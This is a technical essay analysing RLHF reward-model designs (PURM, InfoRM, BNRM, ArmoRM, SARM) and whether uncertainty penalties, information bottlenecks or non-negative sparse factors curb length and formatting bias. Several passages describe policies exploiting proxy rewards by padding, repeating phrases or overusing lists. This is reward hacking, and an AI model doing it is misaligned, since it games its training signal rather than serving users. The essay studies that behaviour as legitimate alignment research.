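PURM's penalty is 10 times the average overlap between an answer's score distribution and those of the policy's other recent answers, rather than s itself. The overlap is 1 for identical distributions and close to 0 for distant ones, so an answer that scores far above the others counts as more certain. Suppose all the other answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An answer with the same standard deviation and a length bonus of 0.2 then leads by 0.25 after the penalty is subtracted, and one with a mean of 1 leads by 2.2. The penalty still enlarges the lead of high-scoring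 answers when the other scores vary more, but by less.

Sun and colleagues nevertheless found that the overlap worked better than s. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy with PPO and compared its answers with GPT-4o's.

| Reward | Steps until the best result | Best win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One Bradley-Terry model | 640 | 49.1% |
| Five models, mean | 896 | 47.0% |
| Five models, lowest score | 896 | 50.3% |
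| Five models, mean minus variance | 896 | 47.8% |
| PURM | 960 | 54.7% |

PURM delayed the decline and reached the highest win rate. Without the penalty, it performed about as well as the single Bradley-Terry model, so the gain depended on the penalty. But the penalty also magnifies high scores, so caution about unfamiliar answers may not have caused the gain.

### A bottleneck in place of a penalty

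*InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also represents each answer by a distribution, but it aims to remove information unrelated to human preferences. The paper gives length bias as an example of what a reward model may pick up. The method passes each answer through a variational information bottleneck. The language model produces a mean m and a standard deviation s for each coordinate of a small latent representation, the method draws a random value for each coordinate, and another network turns these values into a score.

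Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss plus a charge for information. For one coordinate, the charge is the KL divergence from a standard normal distribution:

½(m² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

A coordinate with m = 0 and s = 1 for every answer carries no information and incurs no penalty. If a coordinate instead has m = 1 for the longer answer and m = −1 for the shorter one, with s = 0.5 for both, it identifies the longer answer almost perfectly and incurs a penalty of 0.82 per answer, or 1.64 per pair.

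Whether training keeps this coordinate depends on how well length predicts the labels. When the longer answer wins 65 of 100 pairs, knowing which is longer reduces the loss by 0.046 per pair. With this encoding, that reduction outweighs the bottleneck's penalty only if the penalty has a weight below about 0.03. An estimate of quality that is right 70 per cent of the time reduces the loss by 0.082, which outweighs the penalty up to a weight of about 0.05. A weight between the two would remove length and keep quality. But if the longer answer won 75 of 100 pairs, length would be the better predictor, and some weights would remove the estimate of quality and keep length. The bottleneck discards what predicts the labels poorly, so it can keep a length bias that comes from the labels, since such a bias predicts them by definition.

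Unlike the Bayesian methods above, InfoRM has randomness in the representation of each answer rather than in the weights, and it doesn't subtract anything from the score of an uncertain answer. Duan and colleagues' BNRM also infers latent variables for each answer, but requires them to be non-negative.

In a simulation with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, the gold score kept rising during PPO with InfoRM but eventually fell with a standard reward model. This held both with clean labels and when 25 per cent of the labels were deliberately wrong. The result was more modest in Li, Cheng and colleagues' comparison of length corrections, where the InfoRM policy's average excluding TriviaQA was only about 0.2 points above the starting model's.

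### More data make a biased weight more certain

Suppose the longer answer keeps winning 65 per cent of the time as the dataset grows, and a padded answer is no better than a short one. The bonus of 0.62 is then entirely error. The table shows how much of it remains after subtracting either two standard deviations or 10 times the variance, which is the cautious adjustment for β = 0.05.

| Preference pairs | Standard deviation | Bonus after subtracting two standard deviations | Bonus after subtracting 10 times the variance |
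|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

With 100 pairs, either penalty removes at least about two thirds of the bonus. Even so, a lead of 0.20 at β = 0.05 gives odds of 55 to 1 in favour of the longer answer. With 10,000 pairs, the penalties remove almost nothing.

*RewardUQ* (2026) sets the standard that an uncertainty-aware reward model should be well calibrated to the true preference probabilities. Longer answers win 65 per cent of the time, so a perfectly calibrated model will still predict that rate, and its posterior is not faulty for doing so.

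An experiment by Sun and colleagues shows the same effect in a full-sized reward model. They reversed a growing share of the preference labels and measured PURM's uncertainty. It rose until half the labels were reversed, then fell as the model became more confident in the reversed preference. They rightly regard this as correct behaviour for aleatoric uncertainty, but it means that uncertainty can be low even when the model's preference is the opposite of what people want.

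The same limit applies to other uses of uncertainty. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* mentions recent work that sends uncertain cases to a stronger language-model judge. A padded answer would not reach that judge if the reward model scored it too highly with low uncertainty.

A posterior does expose the problem in one case, when the longer answer is always the better one in the training data. The choices then determine only the sum of the weights on length and quality, which is 0.62, and not how it is divided between them. If each weight has a prior with a standard deviation of 1, each ends up with a mean of about 0.3 and a standard deviation of about 0.7, however many pairs there are. Padding an answer without improving it then adds 0.3 points to the reward, while a penalty of two standard deviations subtracts 1.4. But the same is true of improving an answer without lengthening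 it, so the penalty deters both.

This protection weakens quickly once the two features sometimes disagree. If their correlation across pairs is 0.99, the standard deviation of the length weight is about seven times what it would be without correlation. With 10,000 pairs, the standard deviation is 0.15, and subtracting two standard deviations removes 0.30 of the bonus. With a million pairs, it removes only 0.03. In the earlier example, where the estimate of quality was right 70 per cent of the time, the correlation was just 0.12 and had almost no effect on the uncertainty.

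New data can reduce the bias, but only if they differ in kind from the existing data. Adding 10,000 matched pairs in which padding wins only half the time would lower the weight in the one-feature model from 0.62 to 0.30. The reward model in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) updates its posterior from a few demonstrations given during use, which may offer a way to supply such evidence later. In both cases, the correction comes from moving the mean rather than from penalising the spread.

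### When long answers lie outside the data

A defender of uncertainty penalties can reply that if a policy keeps adding words, it will eventually write answers longer than any in the reward model's training data, and a Bayesian reward model should be uncertain about those.

The reply depends on how fast the uncertainty grows. Suppose the two answers in every training pair differ by 100 words, so that the bonus is 0.62 per 100 words. In a linear head, an answer that is 1,000 words longer gets a bonus of 6.2 points, and after 10,000 pairs the standard deviation of that bonus is 0.21. Subtracting two standard deviations leaves 5.8. The bonus and the standard deviation are both proportional to length, so this penalty removes 7 per cent of the bonus at any length, and the reward keeps rising. A variance penalty eventually outgrows the bonus, as it does with ensembles, because variance grows with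 the square of length. If 10 times the variance is subtracted, the reward peaks at about 70 extra words after 100 pairs, but at about 7,000 extra words after 10,000 pairs.

Very long answers, however, usually differ from short ones in more than length, which strengthens the reply. Yang and colleagues show an overoptimised answer to a question about companies that give back to the community. It repeats phrases about ensuring compliance, integrity and quality until it breaks off. The proxy scored it 7.1, while the gold model scored it −0.9. Few training answers look like that, so its hidden state probably lies in directions that the data leave uncertain. An uncertainty penalty can therefore deter this kind of length even if the model has little uncertainty that longer is better.

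The form of the posterior also matters. In a Gaussian process with the most common kernel, the influence of each training answer fades with distance. Far from all training answers, the predicted score returns to its prior mean and the uncertainty to its full prior width. The length bonus therefore disappears there, but it doesn't in a linear head.

But a policy can exploit length a lot without going that far. In the earlier example, answers averaged 600 tokens with a standard deviation of 100, and the best policy raised the average to 800. If lengths in the preference data follow the same distribution, 10,000 pairs contain about 450 answers of at least 800 tokens, so the reward model has plenty of evidence about them. With a standard deviation of 200, the average rose to 1,400 tokens, and the same number of pairs would probably contain no answer that long. The reply holds in that case if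 the uncertainty grows faster than the bonus.

The uncertainty penalty is even weaker against formatting bias. Eisenstein and colleagues' policy learned to write far more lists, but the preference data contain hundreds of lists, so no single one is unusual. A penalty calculated separately for each answer can't reflect that the policy now writes lists far too often.

AdvPO can detect an increase in the share of lists, since it compares averages, but the penalty may be tiny. Suppose one coordinate of the hidden state is 1 for a list and 0 otherwise. With 10,000 pairs in which 8 per cent of responses are lists, as in Eisenstein and colleagues' data, M for that coordinate is 1,600. Raising the share of lists to their policy's 50 per cent then adds a penalty of 0.42b/40, or about 0.01b. The AdvPO experiments used values of b up to about 3.9, which would make the penalty 0.04 points.

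*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), the successor to InfoRM, uses a penalty that doesn't depend on the amount of preference data. It penalises answers whose representations are far from those of the answers the model gave before reinforcement learning, relative to the normal variation among those earlier answers. A shift of one standard deviation in length receives the same penalty whether the reward model learned from 100 preference pairs or a million. The KL penalty is also independent of the amount of preference data, and both methods penalise changes that improve the answers.

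### Length and formatting in the experiments

The main experiments above did not test whether these penalties reduce padding or formatting. Yang et al., Lou et al., Sun et al. and the AdvPO researchers all measured overall quality, and none reported the length or formatting of the answers.

The judging instructions make it hard to infer anything about length from the win rates. Sun and colleagues told their judge, GPT-4o-mini, to value conciseness but also not to mark down long responses. Lou and colleagues told theirs to ignore length. In the AdvPO experiments, the instructions for judging conversations also said to ignore length, while those for judging summaries favoured concise summaries. AdvPO had its largest lead over PPO on summaries. This could be because its summaries were shorter, but the reference answers could equally explain it.

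The only direct evidence about formatting comes from sample responses to two prompts that Sun and colleagues publish, one about safe amounts of alcohol and one about getting free clothes. In both cases, the policy trained on a Bradley-Terry model lectured the user, while the PURM policy gave useful advice. Both policies wrote long answers with numbered headings and bold type. Two examples can't establish a rate, and the starting model may have written that way already, but neither example suggests that the penalty discouraged this style.

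## What changes when a reward is built from non-negative factors?

An uncertainty penalty lowers scores that rest on little evidence, so it does not remove a well-supported preference for length. A non-negative reward model instead changes how the score is computed. In an ordinary linear head, each coordinate of the hidden state can raise or lower the score, because coordinates and weights can both be negative. A non-negative model keeps its factors' activations and weights at or above zero. The hope is that each factor will correspond to one recognisable property of the answer, and that length and formatting will fall into factors with little or no weight.

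### Factors that can only add

The best-known demonstration of non-negative factors is by Lee and Seung (1999), in *Learning the parts of objects by non-negative matrix factorization*. They took 2,429 photographs of faces, each 19 pixels by 19, and arranged them as a matrix V with one column of 361 pixel values per face. Non-negative matrix factorisation looks for two smaller matrices, with no negative entries, whose product is close to V:

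V ≈ WH

Each of the 49 columns of W was a small image, and H contained the amount of each image used in each face. The algorithm starts from random non-negative numbers and repeatedly multiplies every entry by a non-negative correction, so no entry can become negative.

The 49 images looked like parts of faces, such as different versions of mouths and noses. Principal component analysis, a standard method that allows negative numbers, produced ghostly whole faces from the same photographs. It reconstructs each photographed face by adding some of these ghostly faces and subtracting others.

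A two-pixel example shows why the constraint matters. Suppose one pixel registers glasses, the other registers a beard, and the three photographs are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If subtraction is allowed, an average face (1, 1) and a contrast (1, −1) can reproduce all three. For example, the face with only glasses is half the average face plus half the contrast. Without subtraction, the average face can't help reproduce that photograph, because any amount of it adds some beard that nothing can remove. The only two non-negative factors that reproduce all three photographs are glasses alone and beard alone.

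Whether the factors look like parts depends on the data as well as the constraint. If the photographs were (2, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 1), the factors could be glasses and beard, but they could equally be the first two photographs. Factors tend to look like parts when some of the data contain one part without the others. Lee and Seung caution that their success with faces does not mean the method can find parts in every collection of images.

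They also applied the method to word counts from 30,991 encyclopedia articles, using 200 factors. Related words ended up in the same factor. The method represented the article on the United States Constitution by combining a factor containing "supreme" and "court" with one containing "president" and "congress". The word "lead" appeared in two factors, once with other metals and once with words such as "rules" and "law".

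### What sparsity contributes

Duan and colleagues base their Bayesian Non-negative Reward Model (BNRM) on a related method for text, Poisson factor analysis. Lee and Seung's algorithm already treats each word count as a Poisson variable, whose average is the sum of the factors' contributions. Poisson factor analysis adds a prior for the strength θ of each factor in a document:

θ ~ Gamma(α, 1)

A gamma distribution produces only positive numbers, and its shape α determines how many are close to zero. About 1 per cent of strengths are below 0.01 when α = 1, compared with about two thirds when α = 0.1. A small α therefore favours explaining each document with a few strong factors and leaving the rest almost inactive.

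Non-negativity stops factors from cancelling one another, while sparsity limits how many contribute to a score. A model can be non-negative with every factor active in every answer, or sparse with some negative weights. Lee and Seung's factors came out sparse without a prior that favoured sparsity, but this isn't guaranteed for other data. A developer can examine each factor if five account for nearly the whole score, but if 1,000 factors each add a little, the developer learns almost nothing from knowing that none of them subtracts.

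### Rewriting an ordinary reward with non-negative factors

On its own, the non-negativity constraint does not rule out any pattern of preferences. Take an ordinary linear reward r = w·z in which every coordinate of z lies between −M and M, and build one factor from each coordinate:

- If the coordinate's weight is positive, use z + M as the factor and keep the weight.
- If the weight is negative, use M − z as the factor and make the weight positive.

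All the factors and weights are now non-negative. Each coordinate contributes M|w| more than it did before, so the new score is

w·z + M Σ|wᵢ|

The extra amount is the same for every answer, so it doesn't change the predicted preferences or the best policy. The rewritten model therefore has exactly the same biases as the original.

A non-negative reward model cannot subtract points for length, but it can add points for brevity. Suppose no answer exceeds 1,000 words. A model that subtracts 0.05 points per 100 words takes 0.1 points from a 200-word answer and 0.3 from a 600-word answer. A non-negative model can instead have a brevity factor equal to the number of words below 1,000. At 0.05 points per 100 words, this factor adds 0.4 points to the 200-word answer and 0.2 to the 600-word answer. The shorter answer leads by 0.2 points in both models. A non-negative model can represent a bonus for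 length directly, because the bonus is already non-negative.

This argument requires an encoder flexible enough to compute the new factors, and in a modern reward model the encoder is a large language model. Duan and colleagues write that the non-negative form does not fundamentally restrict what BNRM can express. They present this as an advantage because the model can still capture complicated preferences, but it also means the model can still capture a length bias.

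Combining non-negativity with sparsity makes rare faults harder to penalise, but it does not target length. Suppose 2 per cent of answers are rude. A reward model that allows negative weights can penalise rudeness through a factor that is active only in those answers. A non-negative model has to reward the absence of rudeness instead, which takes a factor that is active in the other 98 per cent, and a sparse prior discourages that. A bonus for very long answers is still easy to represent, because a factor that is active only above 800 words is both sparse and non-negative.

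Factor 343 in BNRM illustrates the problem. Duan and colleagues asked GPT-5 to describe factors with high weights, and it described this one as capturing mishandled safety requests and low-quality replies. The answer that activated it most strongly, at 0.97, was a refusal to explain how to blow up a balloon. The factor's weight is 0.0302, so it added about 0.03 points to that refusal's score. A helpful answer can still score higher by activating other factors more strongly, but this factor can't lower a bad answer's score. The researchers told GPT-5 that a factor's weight alone does not show whether it represents good or bad behaviour.

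### Two factors and two sets of weights

Suppose a reward model has successfully separated correctness from length, and scores one correct short answer and one wrong long answer.

| Answer | Correctness | Length | Score with weights 1 and 1 | Score with weights 1 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 1 | 0.2 | 1.20 | 1.02 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 1.5 | 1.50 | 0.15 |

With equal weights, the wrong answer scores 0.3 points higher than the correct one. If the starting model is equally likely to write either answer, the best policy at β = 0.05 is about 400 times as likely to write the wrong one. With a weight of 0.1 on length, the correct answer scores 0.87 points higher. The correct answer ranks first when the weight on length is below about 0.77.

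Both sets of weights are non-negative and apply to the same factors, so any reduction in bias has to come from how the model learns its weights. A small weight also doesn't prove that a model relies little on length. If the encoder multiplied the length activations by 10, giving 2 and 15, a weight of 0.1 would produce the same scores as a weight of 1 did before.

### Does sparsity drop the length factor?

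Duan and colleagues argue that sparsity at two levels removes the bias. With sparse activations, only a few factors explain each answer, which should reduce the influence of incidental features. With sparse weights, only a few factors count across the whole dataset. The researchers expect these to be the meaningful factors that stay consistent across the data, while the weights on spurious ones shrink towards zero.

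Sparse weights do remove some spurious factors. Suppose each unit of weight costs a fixed amount c, which is equivalent to a gamma prior with α = 1. Consider a factor by itself, and let it differ by one unit between the two answers in some of the preference pairs. If it favours the chosen answer s times and the rejected answer f times, its most probable weight is above zero only if

(s − f)/2 > c

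The table applies this to four invented factors in a dataset of 10,000 pairs, with c = 15.

| Factor | Pairs in which it differs | Times it favours the chosen answer | Weight without the cost | Weight with the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 10,000 | 6,500 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| A good sign of quality | 1,000 | 800 | 1.39 | 1.30 |
| A chance association | 1,000 | 510 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Absence of a rare but decisive error | 20 | 20 | No finite value | 0 |

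The penalty removes the chance association, as expected from Duan and colleagues' argument. It also removes the rare error, which is the most reliable evidence in the table, but it hardly affects length. A penalty of 300 removes the good sign of quality, while removing length would require a penalty of 1,500. A sparse prior keeps the factors that help most in predicting the labels, and length helps in a great many pairs. InfoRM's bottleneck can keep a length bias for the same reason.

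Sparsity could still remove length if other factors made it redundant, but in the earlier example of 100 pairs, that happened only when the model's estimate of quality was always right. So the argument is strongest for a reward model that already judges quality well.

Duan and colleagues call the surviving factors "invariant", meaning here that their relation to quality holds across different kinds of data. Detecting invariance would require comparing several sources of data, such as one in which people like long answers and one in which they don't. BNRM's training objective instead pools all the pairs, so a preference for length that held throughout the pooled data would look as invariant as a preference for correct answers.

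There is also evidence that sparse factors can isolate a style preference without removing it. One of the sparse features that Movva and colleagues found in the Chatbot Arena data was for formatting. Factor 491, one of BNRM's 20 highest-weighted factors, responds to step-by-step instructions with numbered steps, bullet lists and subheadings. GPT-5 described it as capturing instructional style more than factual depth or correctness. Its weight is 0.0289, almost the same as the 0.0293 of factor 238, which responds to very short answers.

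These weights show that a sparse prior can leave a factor associated with presentation among the most heavily weighted. They don't prove that BNRM has a formatting bias, because numbered steps often make instructions easier to follow, and the descriptions come from a language model that saw a sample of answers.

### When are the factors unique?

A reward model may predict well without having separated its factors correctly. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that no method can recover the underlying factors of unlabelled data without built-in assumptions about both the model and the data. For example, if correctness and length were independent and normally distributed with the same variance, their sum and difference would be independent too, so no one could tell from the data which pair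 was the real one.

The theorem does not rule out BNRM's approach, because non-negativity and sparsity are the kind of assumptions it requires. But the assumptions have to suit the data. Non-negativity does not necessarily exclude the difference between correctness and length, which is sometimes below zero, because an encoder can add a constant to make it non-negative if the values are bounded. In their experiments, Locatello and colleagues found that methods achieved the statistical properties their losses encouraged, but that the well-separated models could not be identified without labels. The extended version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that different measures of separation do not always agree. Preference labels give a reward model some supervision, but only about which total score should be higher.

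Duan and colleagues go further and state that BNRM's factorisation is mathematically guaranteed to be unique, apart from the order and scale of the factors. They rely on Gillis and Rajkó (2022), in *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, who studied when an individual factor is the same in every exact factorisation of a matrix. One of their theorems guarantees this for a factor that meets two conditions:

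- At least one data point consists of that factor alone, like the photograph with glasses and no beard.
- Among the entries where that factor is zero, the other factors remain linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the rest.

The second condition is stricter than sparsity. Gillis and Rajkó give a matrix in which one factor appears alone in the data and has a zero where the other two are positive. The matrix also has another exact factorisation without that factor.

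The theorem also assumes that the matrix's rank, its number of linearly independent columns, equals the number of factors. The faces had 361 pixel values each, so their matrix could have a high rank. A reward model gives each answer one score, and a single column of scores has a rank of at most 1. The theorem therefore covers only a reward with one factor, so Duan and colleagues can't apply it to BNRM, which has 1,024.

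The two-factor example shows the ambiguity. With both weights at 1, the correct answer's activations of 1 for correctness and 0.2 for length give a score of 1.2. Suppose we subtract a tenth of each answer's correctness activation from its length activation and raise the weight on correctness to 1.1. The correct answer's activations become 1 and 0.1, and its score is still 1.1 + 0.1 = 1.2. The wrong answer has no correctness, so its activations and its score of 1.5 don't change. No preference data could distinguish the two versions because they give the same scores, but length accounts for 17 per cent of the correct answer's score in the first and 8 per cent in the second.

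This exchange is possible because length is active wherever correctness is. Gillis and Rajkó prove that a factor cannot be unique if it is active everywhere that another factor is active. Every answer has some length, so a factor that measures length directly can never be unique. A prior can make one version more probable than the other, but the answer then comes from the prior, not from people's choices. Duan and colleagues also tested the empirical question of whether training tends to find similar factors each time.

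### Named objectives and a non-negative gate

The meaning of each factor can also be defined in advance. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) did this in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* with a reward model called ArmoRM. It predicts ratings for 19 named objectives, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, using a linear layer trained on eight datasets of ratings. A second network, the gate, uses the prompt to assign each objective a non-negative weight, and the weights add up to 1. Safety can therefore get more weight when a prompt could lead to a dangerous answer, and helpfulness can get more weight when the prompt is a request for help with mathematics.

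In a hypothetical example from Wang and colleagues, if 60 per cent of an answer's score came from its length and 40 per cent from its helpfulness, a developer could see the bias and adjust the weights. Such percentages have a fixed meaning when the objectives are named, because human or model ratings determine what each objective measures.

But the ArmoRM paper reports that most of the objectives were highly correlated with verbosity, and that non-negative weights would pass this bias on to the final score. Suppose padding raises an answer's rating by 0.1 on every objective. Any non-negative weights that add up to 1 then raise the final score by exactly 0.1, so the gate cannot reduce the effect. Unlike the encoder in the earlier rewriting argument, which could create a brevity factor, ArmoRM's gate has to work with the objectives it is given, and the non-negativity constraint prevents it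 from correcting the bias by giving verbosity a negative weight.

Wang and colleagues therefore subtract verbosity before the gate does its work:

adjusted objective = objective − λ · verbosity

The adjustment subtracts λ times the verbosity rating from each objective's rating, with λ chosen separately for each objective so that the adjusted ratings have no rank correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback. Suppose λ is 0.5 for helpfulness. A padded answer rated 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.8 for verbosity gets 0.2 after the adjustment, and a concise one rated 0.5 and 0.3 gets 0.35. The subtraction reverses the ranking, and a purely non-negative reward has no such subtraction. This correction has the usual weaknesses of removing a correlation on one fixed dataset. For example, the adjusted ratings may still correlate with verbosity on other data.

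ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its backbone and 89.3 for a reward model with 340 billion parameters. Relative to the Bradley-Terry model, accuracy rose from 65.1 to 76.8 per cent on the difficult chat questions and fell from 99.4 to 96.9 per cent on the easier ones. ArmoRM added new ratings, a gate and a verbosity correction, so the overall gain doesn't show how much the correction helped.

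*reward-lens* (2026), which introduces a software library for inspecting reward models, compares ArmoRM with a Skywork model that has a single score. The researchers measured how far through its network each model had formed half of its final preference between two answers. Skywork consistently reached that point about 90 per cent of the way through. ArmoRM reached it earlier on average, but the point varied much more from pair to pair. The researchers attribute this to the gate, but the two models also differ in their training data, so the comparison can't establish the cause. The final scores for the two answers differed by 4 to 10 points in Skywork and only 0.02 to 0.10 in ArmoRM, so a KL penalty that suits one model would be far too weak or too strong for the other.

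### Factors from a sparse autoencoder

ArmoRM's named objectives require ratings for each one. Sparse autoencoders can find factors without them. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model called SARM in two stages:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct hidden states from the middle layer of a Llama-3 model, using about a billion tokens of general text. For the 8-billion-parameter version, whose hidden states have 4,096 coordinates, this gives 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active at a time.
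2. They removed the layers above the middle one, attached the autoencoder's encoder and froze it. They then trained the remaining language-model layers and a linear head on about 80,000 Skywork preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

SARM's score is a weighted sum of its active features. These features have to reconstruct thousands of numbers for each piece of text, which constrains them far more than a single reward would. In this respect SARM is closer than BNRM to Lee and Seung's factorisation of faces. However, the lower layers keep changing during the second stage, so the preference data can still alter what activates a feature.

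An active feature in SARM has a positive activation, but its weight can be positive or negative. The model can therefore penalise a rare fault directly, without needing a factor for the fault's absence. GPT-4o described the features from examples of text that activated them. One with a positive weight responds to calculations and programming, and another to ethical considerations such as privacy and respect.

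A developer can also change a feature's weight by hand, which doesn't affect the score of any answer in which the feature is inactive. Zhang, Shi and colleagues tested this on a group of safety features and report that scores shifted greatly on the targeted data and changed little elsewhere. Two related methods use sparse autoencoders. *SparseRM* (2025) uses one to find the directions in a language model's hidden states that relate to preferences, then trains a small reward head on those directions alone. *SAFER* (2025) finds safety-related features in an existing reward model and uses them to select preference data to corrupt or clean.

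Up to 192 features can be active in an answer, so the preference for length could be spread over many of them, such as features for lists, closing summaries and repeated caveats. Editing weights would then be a harder correction than if one feature represented length, because setting one weight to zero would remove only part of the bias. The developer would have to decide which features to change, and setting all their weights to zero would also remove whatever they contribute to recognising a complete answer.

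## How does the Bayesian Non-negative Reward Model work?

BNRM keeps the language model and the Bradley-Terry loss of an ordinary reward model but replaces the linear head. The new head draws 1,024 random non-negative activations for each answer, multiplies each by a random non-negative weight, and adds up the products. Duan and colleagues presented it at ICML 2026.

The design comes from the Bayesian Non-negative Decision Layer, an earlier method for classifiers described in *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation and Interpretability via Bayesian Non-Negative Decision Layer* (2025). The method replaces only the last layer of a neural network, using a layer whose activations and weights are random and non-negative. Their spread gives a measure of uncertainty. The images with the highest uncertainty were often ambiguous, such as a wine bottle that the network classified as a wine glass.

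A classifier has a separate set of weights for each class, so a feature can count against "wine glass" by adding to the score for "wine bottle". A reward model has only one score, so a feature in BNRM can't count against a response in this way.

### From hidden state to score

The language model turns the prompt and answer into a hidden state z, as in any reward model. The new head then works in five steps:

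1. A small network multiplies z by a matrix and sets negative results to zero, an operation called ReLU. This gives each of the 1,024 factors an average activation a.
2. A second small network gives each factor a shape k = 1 + softplus(t), where t is the network's output and softplus(t) = ln(1 + exp(t)), which is always positive.
3. The head calculates a scale λ = a / Γ(1 + 1/k) for each factor. Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.
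4. It draws a random number u between 0 and 1 for each factor and calculates the activation θ = λ(−ln(1 − u))^(1/k).
5. It draws 1,024 global weights Φ in the same way, but from learned parameters that do not depend on the answer.

The score is then

r = θ·Φ + ReLU(b)

Step 4 draws a number from a Weibull distribution, which covers only positive numbers. The scale λ sets the size of a typical draw, and the shape k sets the spread. The standard deviation is 52 per cent of the average when k = 2 and 12 per cent when k = 10. Dividing by Γ(1 + 1/k) in step 3 makes the average draw equal to a.

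The bias b is the same for every answer, so it affects no comparison.

Suppose a head has three factors, which happen to respond to correctness, length and apologies. Each has a shape of 2, so Γ(1 + 1/2) is 0.886.

| Factor | Network output | After ReLU | Scale λ | Random u | Activation θ | Weight Φ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.86 | 1.1 | 0.95 |
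| Length | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.3 | 0.10 |
| Apology | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |

For correctness, the scale is 0.8/0.886 = 0.90. The random number is 0.6, and the square root of −ln(1 − 0.6) = 0.916 is 0.957, so the activation is 0.90 × 0.957 = 0.86. With a bias of 0.2, the answer scores 0.95 + 0.10 + 0 + 0.2 = 1.25.

Another draw can give the same answer a different score. If u for correctness were 0.2 instead of 0.6, the activation would be 0.43 and the score 0.77. If the rejected answer scored 0.85, the Bradley-Terry loss would be 0.51 after the first draw and 0.73 after the second.

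### Gamma priors and a Weibull approximation

These steps approximate a Bayesian model of how people's choices arise. In that model, the global weights and each answer's activations come from gamma priors, the reward is the sum of their products, and people choose between answers according to the Bradley-Terry model. Training should then find the posterior over Φ and θ.

This posterior has no exact formula, so Duan and colleagues use variational inference, which searches a simple family of distributions for the one closest to the posterior. Searching separately for every answer would be slow, so the two small networks learn to compute a shape and scale directly from a hidden state, which lets the head handle a new answer in a single pass.

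The priors are gamma distributions, but the model samples from Weibull distributions so that gradients can pass through the sampling step. Common methods of sampling from a gamma distribution propose values and reject some of them, and gradients can't pass through a rejection. A Weibull draw comes from a formula, so training can calculate how it would change if the scale or shape changed. In the example, raising the scale for correctness by 0.1 while keeping u at 0.6 raises the activation by 0.096 and the score by 0.105. The gradients then pass to the small networks and the language model beneath them.

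The gamma and Weibull families also overlap, since both give exponential distributions when the shape parameter is 1.

### Where the zeros come from

Duan and colleagues argue that sparsity removes biases, both in the activations and in the global weights. For this argument to hold, many of the activations and weights must be zero or close to zero.

ReLU can produce exact zeros, so the apology factor in the example has a scale of zero and its activation is zero whatever the value of u. The random draw rarely produces small values, because step 2 keeps the shape above 1. A Weibull draw falls below one hundredth of its scale about 10 per cent of the time when k = 0.5, but only 1 per cent when k = 1 and 0.01 per cent when k = 2. The paper's main text gives the shape as softplus alone, which would allow values below 1, but the algorithm in the appendix adds the 1.

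ReLU passes back no gradient when its input is negative, which affects global weights more than activations. A factor's activation can be zero for one answer and positive for another, so training can still adjust that factor. Its global weight has the same ReLU input for every answer. If that input becomes negative, the factor contributes nothing to any score, and the loss provides no gradient to turn it back on.

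Some factors may be off before training starts. If the inputs for the global weights begin at random values spread evenly around zero, as is common, about half of them would be negative and give weights of zero. These zeros would come from chance and wouldn't indicate which factors are spurious.

The published weights may be close to their starting values. By default, PyTorch starts a layer of this size with weights spread evenly between about −0.031 and 0.031. The three global weights that Duan and colleagues publish from their 20 largest lie between 0.0289 and 0.0302, about where the largest starting weights would be. This may be a coincidence, since the paper does not give the starting values. But the argument about suppressing biases depends on training having set these weights, and their size alone doesn't show that it did.

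The paper also gives a theoretical reason to want sparsity, a bound on how much worse a model does on unfamiliar data. The bound includes the term

√s / μ

where s is the number of active factors and μ is the incoherence of the dictionary Φ. Incoherence measures how far any s entries of the dictionary are from being weighted sums of one another. In sparse coding, the theory from which the bound comes, each entry is usually a long vector. In BNRM each entry is a single positive number, and any positive number is a multiple of any other. With two or more active factors, μ is therefore zero and the bound is infinite, so it guarantees nothing about BNRM.

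### The training objective

For one preference pair, the loss is

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) + η(KL_θ + KL_Φ)

The two KL terms measure how far the fitted Weibull distributions are from the gamma priors. They are separate from the KL penalty on the policy, which applies only later. Duan and colleagues set η to 10⁻⁵.

In a standard variational objective, η would be 1. BNRM could not learn anything with that setting, because the gamma prior for an answer's activations does not depend on the answer's text. Under the prior, each of two answers is equally likely to score higher, so every choice has a probability of 0.5. With η = 1, a variational loss can't fall below the negative log probability of the data under the prior. For BNRM, that averages −log 0.5 = 0.693 per choice, the same loss as guessing. To predict people's choices, the activations have to depart from their prior, and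 a small η reduces the penalty for doing so.

Multiplying the KL terms by 10⁻⁵ is equivalent to leaving them unscaled and counting every choice 100,000 times. The fitted distribution of θ is therefore not an ordinary posterior, because one person's choice counts as overwhelming evidence.

The same η is more reasonable for the global weights. The algorithm averages the Bradley-Terry loss over pairs, but all pairs share one set of global weights. Under Bayes' rule, KL_Φ would therefore have a weight of 1 divided by the number of pairs, which is 10⁻⁵ for 100,000 pairs. Duan and colleagues used the same η for 40,000 pairs and for 400,000. With η fixed, the spread of Φ does not shrink as the dataset grows, unlike the spread of a true posterior.

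### Which way the prior pulls

The algorithm sets the shape and rate of both gamma priors to 1, which gives an exponential distribution with an average of 1. For a Weibull distribution of any fixed shape, changing its average from 1 to m adds this amount to the KL term:

m − 1 − ln m

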